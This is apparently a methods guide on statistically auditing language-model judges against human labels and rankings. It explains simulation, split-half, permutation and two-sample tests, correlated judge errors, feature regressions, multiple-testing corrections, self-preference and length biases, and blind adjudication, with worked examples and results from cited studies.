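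Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the verdicts. Earlier work such as JuStRank had suggested that judges can disagree with people on single items and still rank systems well, so they predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, with a range of 0.17 to 0.89, so the prediction failed. Excluding the weakest of the five judges raises the median tau to 0.78, which is still below the predicted 0.8. Han and Kim had planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it for a logistical reason after seeing results from three of the others.

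To find out whether random error could explain these taus, an auditor can simulate it:

1. Calculate how often the judge gives a tie and, when it names a winner, how often it names the voter's.
2. Create an artificial judge with the same two rates. In each contest it gives a tie, copies the vote or reverses the vote, at random.
3. Rank the systems by the artificial verdicts and calculate tau against the human ranking.
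4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the taus is the range that random error would produce.

A real tau below the range would be evidence that the errors are concentrated on particular systems. All five of Han and Kim's taus lay inside their ranges, even GPT-6 Luna's 0.17. Luna's kappa of 0.05 implies that it chose the voter's winner in only about 54% of the contests it decided. Suppose voters prefer one system to another 65% of the time. A judge that reversed 46% of those votes at random would prefer that system only 51% of the time, and with about 120 contests per pair, chance could easily put the other system ahead. Random error could therefore distort the ranking as much as a strong bias would, which is why Han and Kim say that with nine systems, tau alone can't separate the two.

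A finer measurement could show whether the disagreement is systematic. Each win counted as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0, and the judges' scores were compared with the voters' for each provider's systems. In the last three columns, a positive number means the judge scored that provider's systems higher than voters did.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
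| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |

Luna gave Anthropic's systems almost a quarter of a win more per contest than voters did. Voters had ranked those three systems last, so this preference probably explains much of Luna's low tau. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite scored their own providers' systems higher than voters did, while Haiku scored its own provider's lower. All five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Each figure comes from at least 870 contests, too many for chance to explain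 gaps of 0.1 or more. The judges therefore diverged systematically from the voters, which the test based on tau had not detected.

The simulation is also too lenient because it counts every disagreement with a voter as the judge's error, even though a perfect judge would disagree with many individual votes. The artificial judge copies the noise in those votes and then adds more noise, so its taus are too low and a biased judge passes more easily.

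The effect of errors on a ranking also depends on which pairs they occur in. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all chose the human's winner in 60% of comparisons. Moving the errors from close pairs to pairs far apart in quality sharply lowered the correlation with the true ranking, although the agreement rate stayed the same. Real judges are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, where errors do little harm to the ranking. When Brocai and Becker had the small model Gemma-3-4B compare school texts for readability, it kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs after they swapped the order of the texts. Its ranking still correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts.

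An auditor can account for the gap in quality between paired items by calculating the disagreement rate separately for close, intermediate and distant pairs and giving the artificial judge all three rates. Frequent errors on distant pairs are worth examining in any case, since random inconsistency should rarely reverse the ranking of two items that differ greatly in quality.

### Comparing the model with half of the people

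The noise in the human labels can also be measured directly, by setting people against people:

1. Divide the people at random into two halves, keeping each person's labels together.
2. Build a ranking from each half and calculate the correlation between them.
3. Calculate the correlation between the model ranking and one of the halves.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and compare the two average correlations.

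If the model's ranking agrees with the ranking from one half of the human sample much less than the other half's ranking does, noise in the human labels can't fully explain the disagreement. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, made this comparison on a survey of Baltimore and its suburbs. GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey while playing 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey. The team ranked the questions by average answer, by how much answers varied, and by how differently two groups answered. They registered the model's rankings before 1,161 real people took the 2026 survey, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

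| Questions ranked by | Two halves of the people | Model and one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| City minus county | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black minus White | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Full-time minus unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Conservative minus liberal | 0.35 | 0.03 |

For the average answer, the human ranking is almost free of noise, so the shortfall comes from the model. For employment, the model predicts one half of the respondents about as well as the other half does, but this is a low bar because only 51 respondents were unemployed, which makes both halves noisy. A perfect prediction would correlate with a half-sample at about √0.55, or 0.74, by the same reasoning that gives the ceilings for essay marks. The correlation between halves, which Bafna and colleagues treat as the ceiling, is therefore too low.

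*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) contains a more extreme case. When an audit of model judges averaged workers' ratings by occupation, the averages from two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.049. Even an error-free judge might then correlate at only about 0.30 with the full sample, so a low correlation would provide almost no information about the judge.

A gap between the two correlations still doesn't prove systematic divergence. The judge may be noisy too, which the auditor can check by splitting its repeated runs in the same way. The people may also have changed their minds between two rounds of data collection. Bafna and colleagues ruled this out with 44 questions that appeared in both years. They ranked the questions by average answer in each year, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98.

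On a scale from 0 to 1, the model missed the average answer by 0.05 on questions about connectivity and by 0.17 on questions about the neighbourhood. It did worst where the answer depended on a particular street or the local housing market. This pattern suggests systematic divergence, but 22 questions are too few to measure it precisely. The model's correlation with the full sample was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.90.

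### Shuffling the "human" and "model" tags

A permutation test starts by assuming that the model judges like another person. If so, swapping the labels "human" and "model" on two verdicts about the same pair should make no difference.

In an invented example, a teacher and a judge each compare all 190 pairs among 20 essays and disagree on 60, with each essay involved in six of the disagreements. The auditor proceeds as follows:

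1. For each essay, subtract its wins with the teacher from its wins with the judge. Square the differences and add them up.
2. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the two tags if it lands heads. Recalculate the total.
3. Repeat step 2 N times and count the b shuffles whose total is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1).

*UtilityBench* (2026) uses this formula for the p-value. Adding one counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.0001.

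Every disagreement gives one essay an extra win with the judge and takes one from another, so the shuffled totals average 2 × 60 = 120. One shuffle in twenty gives a total above about 180. If five short essays each lose all six of their disagreements to longer essays, the real total will be around 300 and the p-value far below 0.001. The agreement rate is 68% with or without this bias.

A significant result can also have a harmless cause. The judge might rank essays exactly as a large group of teachers would, but more consistently than any single teacher. Its disagreements with the teacher would then usually favour the better essay, which raises the total. Plotting the judge's Bradley-Terry strengths against the human ones helps distinguish this case from systematic disagreement. If the judge is only more consistent, the essays lie close to a straight line and the judge's strengths are more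 spread out. Essays far from the line are those the judge places differently from the humans.

What the test can show depends on what is shuffled. *UtilityBench* shuffled the model's scores among records of the same kind and got a p-value of 0.0001. Because that shuffle breaks the link between the human and model scores, the result is strong evidence that the two agree better than chance, but a judge with a large bias could easily pass the same test.

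### A two-sample test for comparisons and rankings

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test for two sets of comparisons that needs almost no assumptions about how people or models choose. Let people compare each pair k times and let the judge do the same. If the first item wins X of the human comparisons and Y of the judge's, the statistic is

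T = Σ [k(X² − X + Y² − Y) − 2(k − 1)XY] / (2k(k − 1)), where the sum runs over all pairs.

If the first item's chance of winning is p with people and q with the judge, the pair adds k(p − q)²/2 to T on average, which is zero only when p equals q. When k = 2, a pair adds 1 if both people choose one item and both of the judge's verdicts choose the other. It subtracts 0.5 if the people split and the judge's verdicts also split. All other outcomes add nothing. When p equals q, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. The general formula allows different numbers of comparisons.

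The test needs at least two comparisons of each pair from each source. If one person chooses A and the judge chooses B, they may have opposite preferences, or both may have no clear preference and have chosen by chance. Rastogi and colleagues proved that with a single comparison per pair, no test can reliably distinguish these possibilities without further assumptions. Many audits collect only one human label for each pair of essays.

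Beyond that minimum, the necessary k grows in proportion to 1/(dε²), where d is the number of items and ε is the typical difference between p and q. With more items, each pair needs fewer comparisons because the evidence adds up across pairs. With 20 essays and an ε of 0.2 (again invented numbers), T averages 4k. The simple version of the test rejects when T reaches 11d, or 220 here, which would take more than 55 comparisons per pair. The permutation version pools the verdicts on each pair and randomly reassigns them to "human" and "model". Shuffled values of T would exceed about 9 only one time in twenty, so four comparisons per pair would usually be enough, though that still requires 760 human labels.

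The test checks whether the probabilities are equal, which is a stricter condition than equal rankings. People may prefer A to B 75% of the time while a judge prefers A every time. Both rank A first, but with enough data the test will reject equality. A rejection is therefore a reason to compare the fitted strengths, not proof that the ranking is wrong.

Assuming a Bradley-Terry model makes small samples more useful, since the model combines results from different pairs and an auditor can fit it even if people have compared each pair only once. Rastogi and colleagues showed that assuming Bradley-Terry or a similar model might reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of up to √d, where d is the number of items, but they didn't find a test that achieves this. Weaker assumptions, such as an overall order in which the better item wins at least half the time, don't reduce the number.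 In their simulations, their test had the same power whether or not the data followed a Bradley-Terry model.

Assuming that comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model can also hide a real difference. Suppose people are evenly split on each pair of items A, B and C, while a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. Whether people or the judge compare them, every item wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted strengths are all equal and a test that compares strengths finds no difference. The test that doesn't assume the model would detect the cycle. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) provides a way to check beforehand whether comparisons fit the model. This check also uses repeated comparisons of each pair.

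For ranked lists, the auditor breaks each list into pairs and calculates T from the pairs. Pairs from the same list aren't independent, because a person who ranks an essay first has decided every comparison involving it. Rastogi and colleagues therefore shuffle whole lists between the two sources. This keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level even when the lists have different lengths, as long as the items in both sources' lists are drawn in the same way.

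They applied the tests to three collections of real data:

- In six crowdsourcing tasks, some workers compared items directly and others rated them. A test of 2,017 direct comparisons against 1,671 comparisons derived from ratings gave a p-value of 0.003.
- In four European football leagues, 801 matches from one season and 788 from the next gave a p-value of 0.971.
- In a survey of sushi preferences, 5,000 people each ranked ten types. The test detected differences by gender, age and region.

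The crowdsourcing result matters when choosing human labels because, if people's ratings differ from their direct choices, comparing human ratings with a judge's pairwise choices may reveal a difference between methods rather than between people and the judge. That result's p-value may be somewhat too small, because each worker gave several answers and the test treats all comparisons as independent. The sushi result shows how readily groups of people differ, so a judge that fails the test against one group may be closer to another.

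### Interpreting a non-significant result

A p-value of 0.971 does not show that every football team was as strong in the second season as in the first. Two teams met at most twice a season, and large changes can go undetected in such sparse data. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be just as compatible with a large bias, as Luna's tau was.

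Whether a test would have noticed a bias also depends on its statistic. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people state their opinion on three topics, on a five-point scale, before and after reading comments from Reddit. Six models received each person's profile and first opinion and predicted the second. The researchers then swapped human and model answers at random within each pair and recalculated the average difference. Only Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from people. (GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.017, but with six models tested, the team required 0.0083.)

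GPT-5-Mini passed easily, with an average difference of 0.01 and a p-value of 0.75, because it erred in both directions and the errors cancelled out. Its predictions were still off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six models. When Pohl and colleagues compared the full distributions of answers, all six models differed significantly from people, mostly because they chose the neutral position too often and the extremes too rarely. Some models also had opposite biases on different topics, which cancelled out in the overall average. A ranking audit that pools several essay questions could miss a bias in the same way.

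An auditor can test how informative a non-significant result is by adding a known bias to simulated data. The auditor takes the random-error judge from the simulation, makes it favour one kind of item by the smallest amount that would matter in practice, and runs the test on many data sets generated this way. If the test detects the bias nine times out of ten, a non-significant result on the real data is good evidence against a bias of that kind and size. If it detects the bias one time in five, the auditor needs more labels or items before drawing any conclusion.

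### Asking a second model

Auditors without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this practice with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite as judges. Human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. The table shows the share of these pairs for which the judges also found a significant winner (coverage), and how often that winner matched the voters' choice (precision).

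| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for two that agreed, which supported the preregistered hypothesis. But the whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes, which left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it. A second model can expose a poor judge by disagreeing with it, but its agreement adds little. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, no better than the best single judges.

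Collecting more verdicts from a poor judge didn't help either. For each pair of systems, Han and Kim looked for the smallest sample (25, 50 or 100) that would identify the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite met this standard with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna didn't meet it at any sample size on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively. On those pairs, the judge either favoured the wrong system or was too evenly split for 100 verdicts to settle the winner. Where it favoured the wrong system, more verdicts would only confirm the mistake. This agrees with a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues on how bias limits the value of extra model labels.

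The three low-cost judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same contests. In the 2,351 contests where all three named a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. A bias that the judges share could explain the gap, but so could noise in the votes, since each contest has only one. If three judges always chose the answer most users prefer, all three would contradict a single voter 25% of the time in contests where 25% of users prefer the other answer. Independence would predict 0.25³, or 1.6%. Han and Kim think noisy votes explain a good part of their result, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when they compared whole systems.

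Studies with better labels show that models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges with reference labels from collections of paired answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Choosing different providers didn't help much: errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and at 0.40 between models from Google alone.

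Shared errors can also make a test look more decisive than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew panels of 100 pairs and had all ten open-weight judges vote on each pair. For one type of question, the result was significant in 79% of panels when the 1,000 votes counted as independent, but in 52% when each pair counted as a single observation.

With several human labels per item, researchers can separate errors that models share from noise in the human votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used items with 100 human labels each, on which people and models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine model judges from seven families provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. To test whether this was because some items are hard for everyone, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed and shuffled each judge's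 errors within the groups. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the real value. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains only a small part of the overlap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have matched it when they agreed.

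## Finding what the model ranks too high or too low

An overall test can show that a judge diverges from people, but not which items it misplaces. To find those, the auditor picks a feature that might affect the judge's ranking, such as length, style, topic or authorship, and checks whether the judge tends to rank items with that feature higher or lower than people do.

### A sign test for one feature

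In an invented audit, a model and a group of teachers each compare 200 pairs of essays, and every pair contains one long essay and one short one. They disagree on 40 pairs. The model prefers the long essay in 31 of these and the short one in nine. If length had nothing to do with the disagreements, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The sign test works out how often 40 tosses would give a split at least this uneven:

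p = 2 × P(at least 31 heads in 40 tosses) ≈ 0.0007.

The model ranks the long essay higher in 78% of disagreements, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 88%. The same test works for other features if the auditor uses only pairs in which one essay has the feature and the other doesn't.

Without a length bias, the model's errors should split evenly only if the teachers chose long and short essays about equally often. Suppose the teachers preferred the short essay in 150 of the 200 pairs, and the model reversed a fifth of their choices at random. It would then wrongly favour the long essay 30 times and the short one 10 times, which is close to the observed split. When human choices are uneven, the auditor should compare error rates instead of counts.

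| | Teachers chose the short essay in 100 pairs | Teachers chose the short essay in 150 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model chose long, teachers chose short | 31 of 100 (31%) | 31 of 150 (21%) |
| Model chose short, teachers chose long | 9 of 100 (9%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

In the right-hand column, the two rates are nearly equal, so the 31 to 9 split is no longer evidence of bias. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the difference between two such rates.

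Comparing rates can mislead when labels are inaccurate. If a group prefers the short essay in 80% of pairs and a single label matches the group's view 75% of the time, 57% of the labels that favour a long essay are wrong, compared with 8% of those that favour a short essay. A model that always agreed with the group would disagree with these wrong labels, so it would seem biased towards short essays. Collecting several labels per pair and using the majority reduces this problem.

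Both tests also treat the disagreements as independent. If one unusual long essay accounts for ten of the 31, the p-value is too small, and the auditor should resample whole essays.

### Regression on several features

Long essays may also have more headings and a wider vocabulary, and a sign test can't separate these features. A regression can estimate the association of each one with disagreement while holding the others fixed. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built such a regression, called Bridge. It assumes that human labels depend on an unobserved preference score, Z_human, and that the judge's score is

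Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X measures a feature of the answer, or the difference in that feature between two answers. A positive γ means that the judge values the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it values the feature less. The number β sets how strongly the judge's score follows human preference. Fitting takes three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability of giving each possible verdict, either from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer or by asking it many times. (The team used 50 samples.)
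2. Convert these probabilities into Z_judge. With two possible verdicts, it is simply the log odds.
3. Rearrange the equation to give Z_human in terms of Z_judge and the features, and find the β and γ values that make the human labels most probable. This step is an ordinal logistic regression, which handles ordered outcomes such as marks from 1 to 5 or win, tie and loss.

Suppose a judge gives the longer of two essays a 70% chance of winning, which is log odds of 0.85. If β is 1 and the difference in length contributes 0.5 of that, the human log odds are 0.35, and the corrected probability that people prefer the longer essay is 59%. In large samples, you can test whether the true γ is zero by dividing the estimated γ by its standard error.

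Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 2,780 answers with human marks from BigGen Bench and 5,000 contests drawn from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features, such as word count and a model's ratings of creativity, and merged those that were closely correlated. The table gives the range of γ across the six judges for features on which all six differed significantly from people.

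| Feature | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text length | −0.39 to −0.83 | −0.54 to −2.05 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.12 to −0.31 | not significant |
| Creativity and engagement | not significant | −0.32 to −1.27 |
| Bold text | not significant | +0.25 to +0.77 |

For length, γ measures how much more the judge favours long answers than people do. Researchers often describe model judges as biased towards long answers, but a judge that favours them will still have a negative γ if people favour them more. Penalising length would then move the judge's ranking further from the human one.

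Random error in the judge's scores could also explain the length result, because the equation for Z_judge has no term for it. If a judge's scores are noisy and people tend to prefer longer answers, length will help predict the human labels even after the regression controls for the judge's score. Bridge will then report a negative γ for a judge with no length bias. An auditor can check for this by replacing the judge's scores with a second person's labels. If those labels also produce a negative γ for length, noise may account for much of the judge's negative γ.

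Bridge needs many labels to detect biases. When Maia Polo and colleagues refitted it on a tenth of the data, which still meant hundreds of labels, it detected only 14% of the effects that were significant in the full BigGen Bench data and 8% of those in Chatbot Arena. Correcting the judge's probabilities takes far fewer labels. With 20 to 320 labels and no features, the fitted model predicted human verdicts better than the raw judge did. Adding features improved the predictions slightly, but most of the gain came from rescaling the judge's scores.

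### Correcting for the number of tests

An auditor who tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the essay result (p = 0.0007) is still significant. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

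Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. Maia Polo and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and remains valid when features are correlated, as length and vocabulary are. For m tests and a tolerated share q, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in place k, that satisfies

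p ≤ k × q / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)).

All findings up to that place count as significant. For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, 15 of 31 features were significant at the 10% level before the correction, and four remained significant after it.

Each additional feature tested makes the significance threshold stricter, so an auditor with few labels should choose three or four features before looking at the data. Other patterns may turn up, but the auditor needs new labels to test them.

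### Why a predictor need not be a cause

A feature can predict disagreement without causing it, so Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers that contained headers and compared its scores with those it gave without the instruction. The regression gave a γ of −1.0 for headers, which was not clearly different from zero, and −3.1 for lists. An auditor who saw only these coefficients would not have guessed what the instruction was. The judge may have applied the instruction to lists as well, or lists may have been a proxy for some other formatting.

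The direct test is to change the feature and leave the content alone. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed answer length. A rewrite can also add or lose information. A judge sometimes changes its verdict even on an unaltered pair, so the auditor should measure how often that happens. People also need to judge the edited versions. If they change their choices just as often as the model and in the same direction, there is no divergence.

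*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five judges on edited pairs and found that length affects them differently. Llama and two Gemini models preferred expanded answers (+0.24 to +0.44, where zero is no preference), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five correctly preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. Style had a larger effect than length for some judges, with values from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) used a regression and found a length bias in three of its four judges, but not in Skywork. Finding a bias in one judge is therefore a reason to test other judges for it, but doesn't justify correcting them.

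### Favouring particular authors and systems

A judge may also rank its own answers too high. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, a 70% increase would mean the model chose them in 68%. The comparison with humans matters because a strong model may deserve to win most of its contests. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for confusing self-bias with real differences in quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, add that earlier work relied mainly on subjective tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the preferred answer was better.

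A judge may pick its own answers more often than humans do for reasons other than authorship. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that answers a question wrongly is also likely to misjudge other answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. This inflates many measurements of self-preference, and they estimate that accounting for it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. An auditor can check for it by comparing how often the judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's wrong answer to the same question.

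Some experiments suggest that models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that as fine-tuning made models better at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose roughly in proportion. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) disguised the answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between answers. The judge may therefore be responding to its own reasoning or choice of content as well as its style, and hiding the author's name or rewording an answer is not enough to remove the bias.

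When the aim is a system ranking, an auditor can measure bias towards each system directly. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested 48 judges on 63 systems that had each answered 500 instructions. (They counted one model with two different prompts as two judges.) The best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. They define a judge's bias towards a system as

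bias = average over opponents of (win rate according to the judge − win rate according to people).

Some judges are also more decisive than people, meaning their win rates lie closer to 0 or 1. When people preferred one system in about 80% of contests, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it in more than 90%. This raises the measured bias towards every strong system and lowers it for every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts each judge's win rate from the human win rate, and measured bias as the difference from that curve.

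In an invented example, people give a system win rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 against three opponents, and the judge gives it 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The raw bias is +0.13. If this judge typically gives 0.68, 0.83 and 0.93 where people give those same three rates, only +0.02 of the bias is specific to the system.

Judges' tau correlated positively with their decisiveness (0.55) and negatively with how much their bias varied from system to system (−0.56). The judges' extra decisiveness may partly reflect noise in the human votes.

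Most judges shared some biases. For example, they often put Athene-70B first and gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38, although people had ranked it 27th. Self-preference appeared in some cases but not consistently. The judge-swap study also found an exception, as Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own provider's systems lower than voters did. However, the human votes and the judges' scores in *JuStRank* came from different sets of prompts. Gera and colleagues chose the sets to be similar, but if a system happened to do better on the judges' prompts, every judge would seem biased towards it.

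### Search results that resemble the judge's own choices

Judges may also favour systems that work the way they do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* compared seven search rankers built on language models with "oracle" rankings, made by sorting documents by their human relevance labels. One oracle ranking matched the labels perfectly, and others contained deliberate errors, such as swapping the best document with the worst. The paper scored the rankings on two years of the Deep Learning track, using human labels and using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The table shows nDCG@10 for the language-model rankers and the four best oracle rankings.

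| Year and source of labels | Language-model rankers | Oracle rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, people | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| 2019, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| 2020, people | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| 2020, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

When scored with human labels, every one of these oracle rankings beats every language-model ranker, and the order is completely reversed when Gemini does the scoring. This comparison exaggerates the bias, however, because the same human labels were used to produce the oracle rankings and to score them, so any mistake in the labels raises the oracle rankings' scores. A second human panel would also have scored the oracle rankings lower, so Gemini may not account for the whole reversal.

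The judge did not seem to favour text written by a model. When another Gemini model rewrote the documents, the judge's score for the perfect ranking hardly changed (from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019, and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020). A more likely explanation is that the judge and the rankers make similar assessments of which documents answer a query.

Judges also overrate relevance in general. On the 2019 data, BM25, a traditional keyword ranker, scored 0.71 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's relevance labels, compared with 0.51 with human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of documents at each of four relevance levels, Gemini mainly rated irrelevant documents as partially relevant and did not systematically overuse the highest level.

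Leniency that raises every system's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but systems differ in how many near-misses they return. Suppose system A returns six relevant documents and four clearly irrelevant ones, while system B returns five relevant documents, four near-misses and one irrelevant document. Human judges who count only the relevant documents put A ahead by six to five. A model that also accepts near-misses puts B ahead by nine to six. The auditor should therefore compare the rate of wrongly accepted documents across systems, since the average over all systems doesn't show whether the ranking will change.

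### Marks that bunch in the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a project of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, compared AI marks with the official marks for psychology exam answers at three British universities. The AI marks came from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives results for the three models combined. A degree band is a class such as a First or an Upper Second.

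| University | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

All three models gave middling marks too often. On average, an essay that a person marked at 75 received several points less from the models, and one marked at 50 received several points more. The spread of AI marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times the human spread, depending on the model and university. Changing the prompts and combining the models did not remove the pattern.

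Even a perfect judge's marks would be less spread out than the human marks. Some essays that humans marked 75 had a generous marker, so the true scores of essays with that mark average below 75, and the reverse holds at the bottom. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, the standard deviation of the true scores would be √0.6, or 0.77, times that of the human marks, so a ratio of 0.82 is unremarkable. Gemini's marks at Cambridge had a ratio of 0.47. Explaining that in the same way would require a reliability of only 0.22, so the marks were probably compressed.

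Compression alone doesn't change a ranking. If a judge turned every mark of 50 into 55 and every mark of 75 into 68, with the rest in proportion, the order would stay the same, although fewer students would get a First. The low values of rho come from other errors.

Length and language may account for some of the differences between AI and human marks. AI marks rose with essay length, sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and the use of connecting words. These effects were small but statistically significant, while human marks had almost no relationship with the same features. AI marks are less noisy than one person's, so a weak relationship reaches significance more easily in them. An auditor should therefore test the difference between the two relationships instead of comparing their p-values.

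### Checking whether the people were wrong

Some divergences may be human errors. A teacher may mark an essay down for untidy handwriting or skim the last few in a pile, while a model reads typed text and doesn't tire. OpRaise acknowledges that the official marks are imperfect measures of quality, and Maia Polo and colleagues note that a gap may reflect a human bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports that Microsoft Bing checked labels against feedback from real searchers and found that a language model could do substantially better than third-party human labellers.

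This reply can excuse any result unless someone tests it. Blind adjudication does so by having new people judge the disputed pairs without knowing who preferred which essay:

1. Select the pairs on which the model and the original labels differ most, along with a random sample of the other disagreements and some pairs on which they agree.
2. Type out handwritten essays, and remove names, marks and earlier comments.
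3. Give each pair, in random order, to at least three people from the same group who have not seen it before, and allow them enough time.
4. Record the majority choice, and only then look up which essay the model and the first teacher preferred.

If a panel re-judged all 40 disagreements in the opening example, the results might look like either column of this table (the numbers are again invented).

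| | Model mostly wrong | Teachers mostly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model chose the long essay, panel chose the short one | 24 of 31 | 9 of 31 |
| Model chose the short essay, panel chose the long one | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

In the left-hand column, the model's confirmed errors favour long essays by 24 to 3, so there is still reason to suspect that the model favours length. In the right-hand column, they split 9 to 6, which is compatible with chance. The teachers' errors in that column are more uneven. The panel found that they wrongly preferred the short essay 22 times and the long one three times.

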